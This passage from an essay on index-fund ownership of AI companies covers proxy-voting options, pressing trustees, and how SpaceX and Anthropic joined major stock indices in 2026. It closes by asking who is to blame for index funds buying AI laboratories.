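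BlackRock's programme is larger because it started with institutions. On 30 June 2026, clients were using it for $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion in eligible assets. *BlackRock has expanded Proxy Voting Choice* (Abdel Majeid and Aguirre, 2024) reports that the programme opened to small investors in February 2024 through a pilot in BlackRock's S&P 500 fund with more than three million US accounts. State Street offers up to 11 outside voting policies, and adoption by its US fund investors grew by 63% (State Street, 2025).

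### Pressing a trustee or changing funds

Workers who save through an employer can do more by persuading the people who run the plan. Nearly 80 retirement plans take part in Vanguard's programme on behalf of over a million members, an average of more than 12,500 per plan. An employee who persuades her plan to choose a different policy moves thousands of times as many votes as she could alone. Large pension funds have still more freedom, because clients with a separate account at BlackRock can decide individual votes at the companies that matter most to them. A trustee could therefore vote against a Microsoft director over AI safety even if no ready-made policy provided for it.

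A saver who writes to a trustee could usefully ask what the fund's manager has said to the three boards about competition and safety testing, and whether the fund would support compulsory audits. The letter works better if dozens of savers sign it.

The table compares the main options. The costs are rough.

| Step | Cost to the saver | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a voting policy | A few minutes | Almost none alone; real if millions do it |
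| Write to a pension trustee or employer | An hour or two | Small, but could move thousands of members' votes |
| Organise other members | Many evenings | The best chance of changing how a large fund votes |
| Ask a member of Congress for compulsory audits | Under an hour | Small, but aimed at a rule that binds every developer |
| Switch to a fund without the three companies | Possible tax, higher fees, less diversification | Almost none on the companies; ends her profit from them |
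| Buy $2,000 of one company's shares and file a proposal | $2,000 invested for three years, plus the work | Puts the question to every shareholder, if the SEC's rule survives |

Her index fund doesn't help with the last step, because the fund owns the Amazon shares and she doesn't. She would have to buy some directly, and so put more money into one of the companies she is worried about.

Whether she ought to do any of this depends on what she knows. If she has no idea that her pension holds Amazon shares, she does nothing wrong by leaving the form blank. Once she understands the danger and knows her options, she should take one or two of the easy steps, just as people should usually vote or sign a reasonable petition, and she is slightly at fault if she does nothing. She needn't spend much of her free time on this, and she may reasonably decide that another cause deserves it more.

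### When index funds buy the AI labs

Until 2026 an index saver could own the leading independent laboratories only through companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Join Nasdaq-100 as CoreWeave's Status Awaits Review* (2026). Whether a saver now owns either company directly depends on which index her fund follows.

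| Index | Rule for very large new listings | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 1000 | Early entry | Joined about a week after listing | Due after trading closes on 11 December 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 | Early entry | Joined within a month | Joins on 21 December 2026 |
| S&P 500 | At least 12 months of trading, and a profit | June 2027 at the earliest | November 2027 at the earliest |

Both faster indices changed their rules in 2026 to admit large companies sooner, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Nasdaq confirmed Anthropic's entry on 3 December.

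S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, considered a similar change. On 30 April it opened a consultation on whether to cut the wait to six months and drop the profit test for companies worth about $112 billion or more. The test requires positive total earnings over the last four quarters and positive earnings in the latest quarter, according to *If S&P Dow Jones rewrites its listing rules* (Roytburg, 2026). The wait was still at least 12 months in mid-November, according to *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* (Terzo, 2026). Anthropic must also pass the profit test if S&P has kept it, so it may be years before the saver's fund owns the company.

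Savers whose funds track the other indices will buy Anthropic shares this month without deciding to. The brokerage Berenberg estimated that index funds could buy more than $19 billion worth in the first month, and the research firm Intropic put the purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the listing. In a blog post, the technology commentator Michael Parekh complains that the funds have to buy whatever the price, and compares them to geese force-fed for foie gras (Parekh, 2026).

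This buying also contributes more to the race than owning Amazon does. The funds mostly buy from other investors after trading begins, so their cash doesn't go to Anthropic. But investors who bought in the listing itself knew that index funds would soon need the shares, so they could pay Anthropic more for them. Faster entry rules can therefore make it cheaper for a laboratory to raise money for computing power.

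The saver has no part in that decision. The index providers wrote the rules, and the fund managers who track the indices could have argued during the consultations that a laboratory's safety record should count, or at least that a year's wait was reasonable. If anyone is to blame for moving millions of people's savings into AI laboratories before most savers noticed, these firms are. A saver who objects to owning a laboratory can for now choose an S&P 500 fund, which could not put her money into SpaceX before June 2027 or into Anthropic before November 2027.
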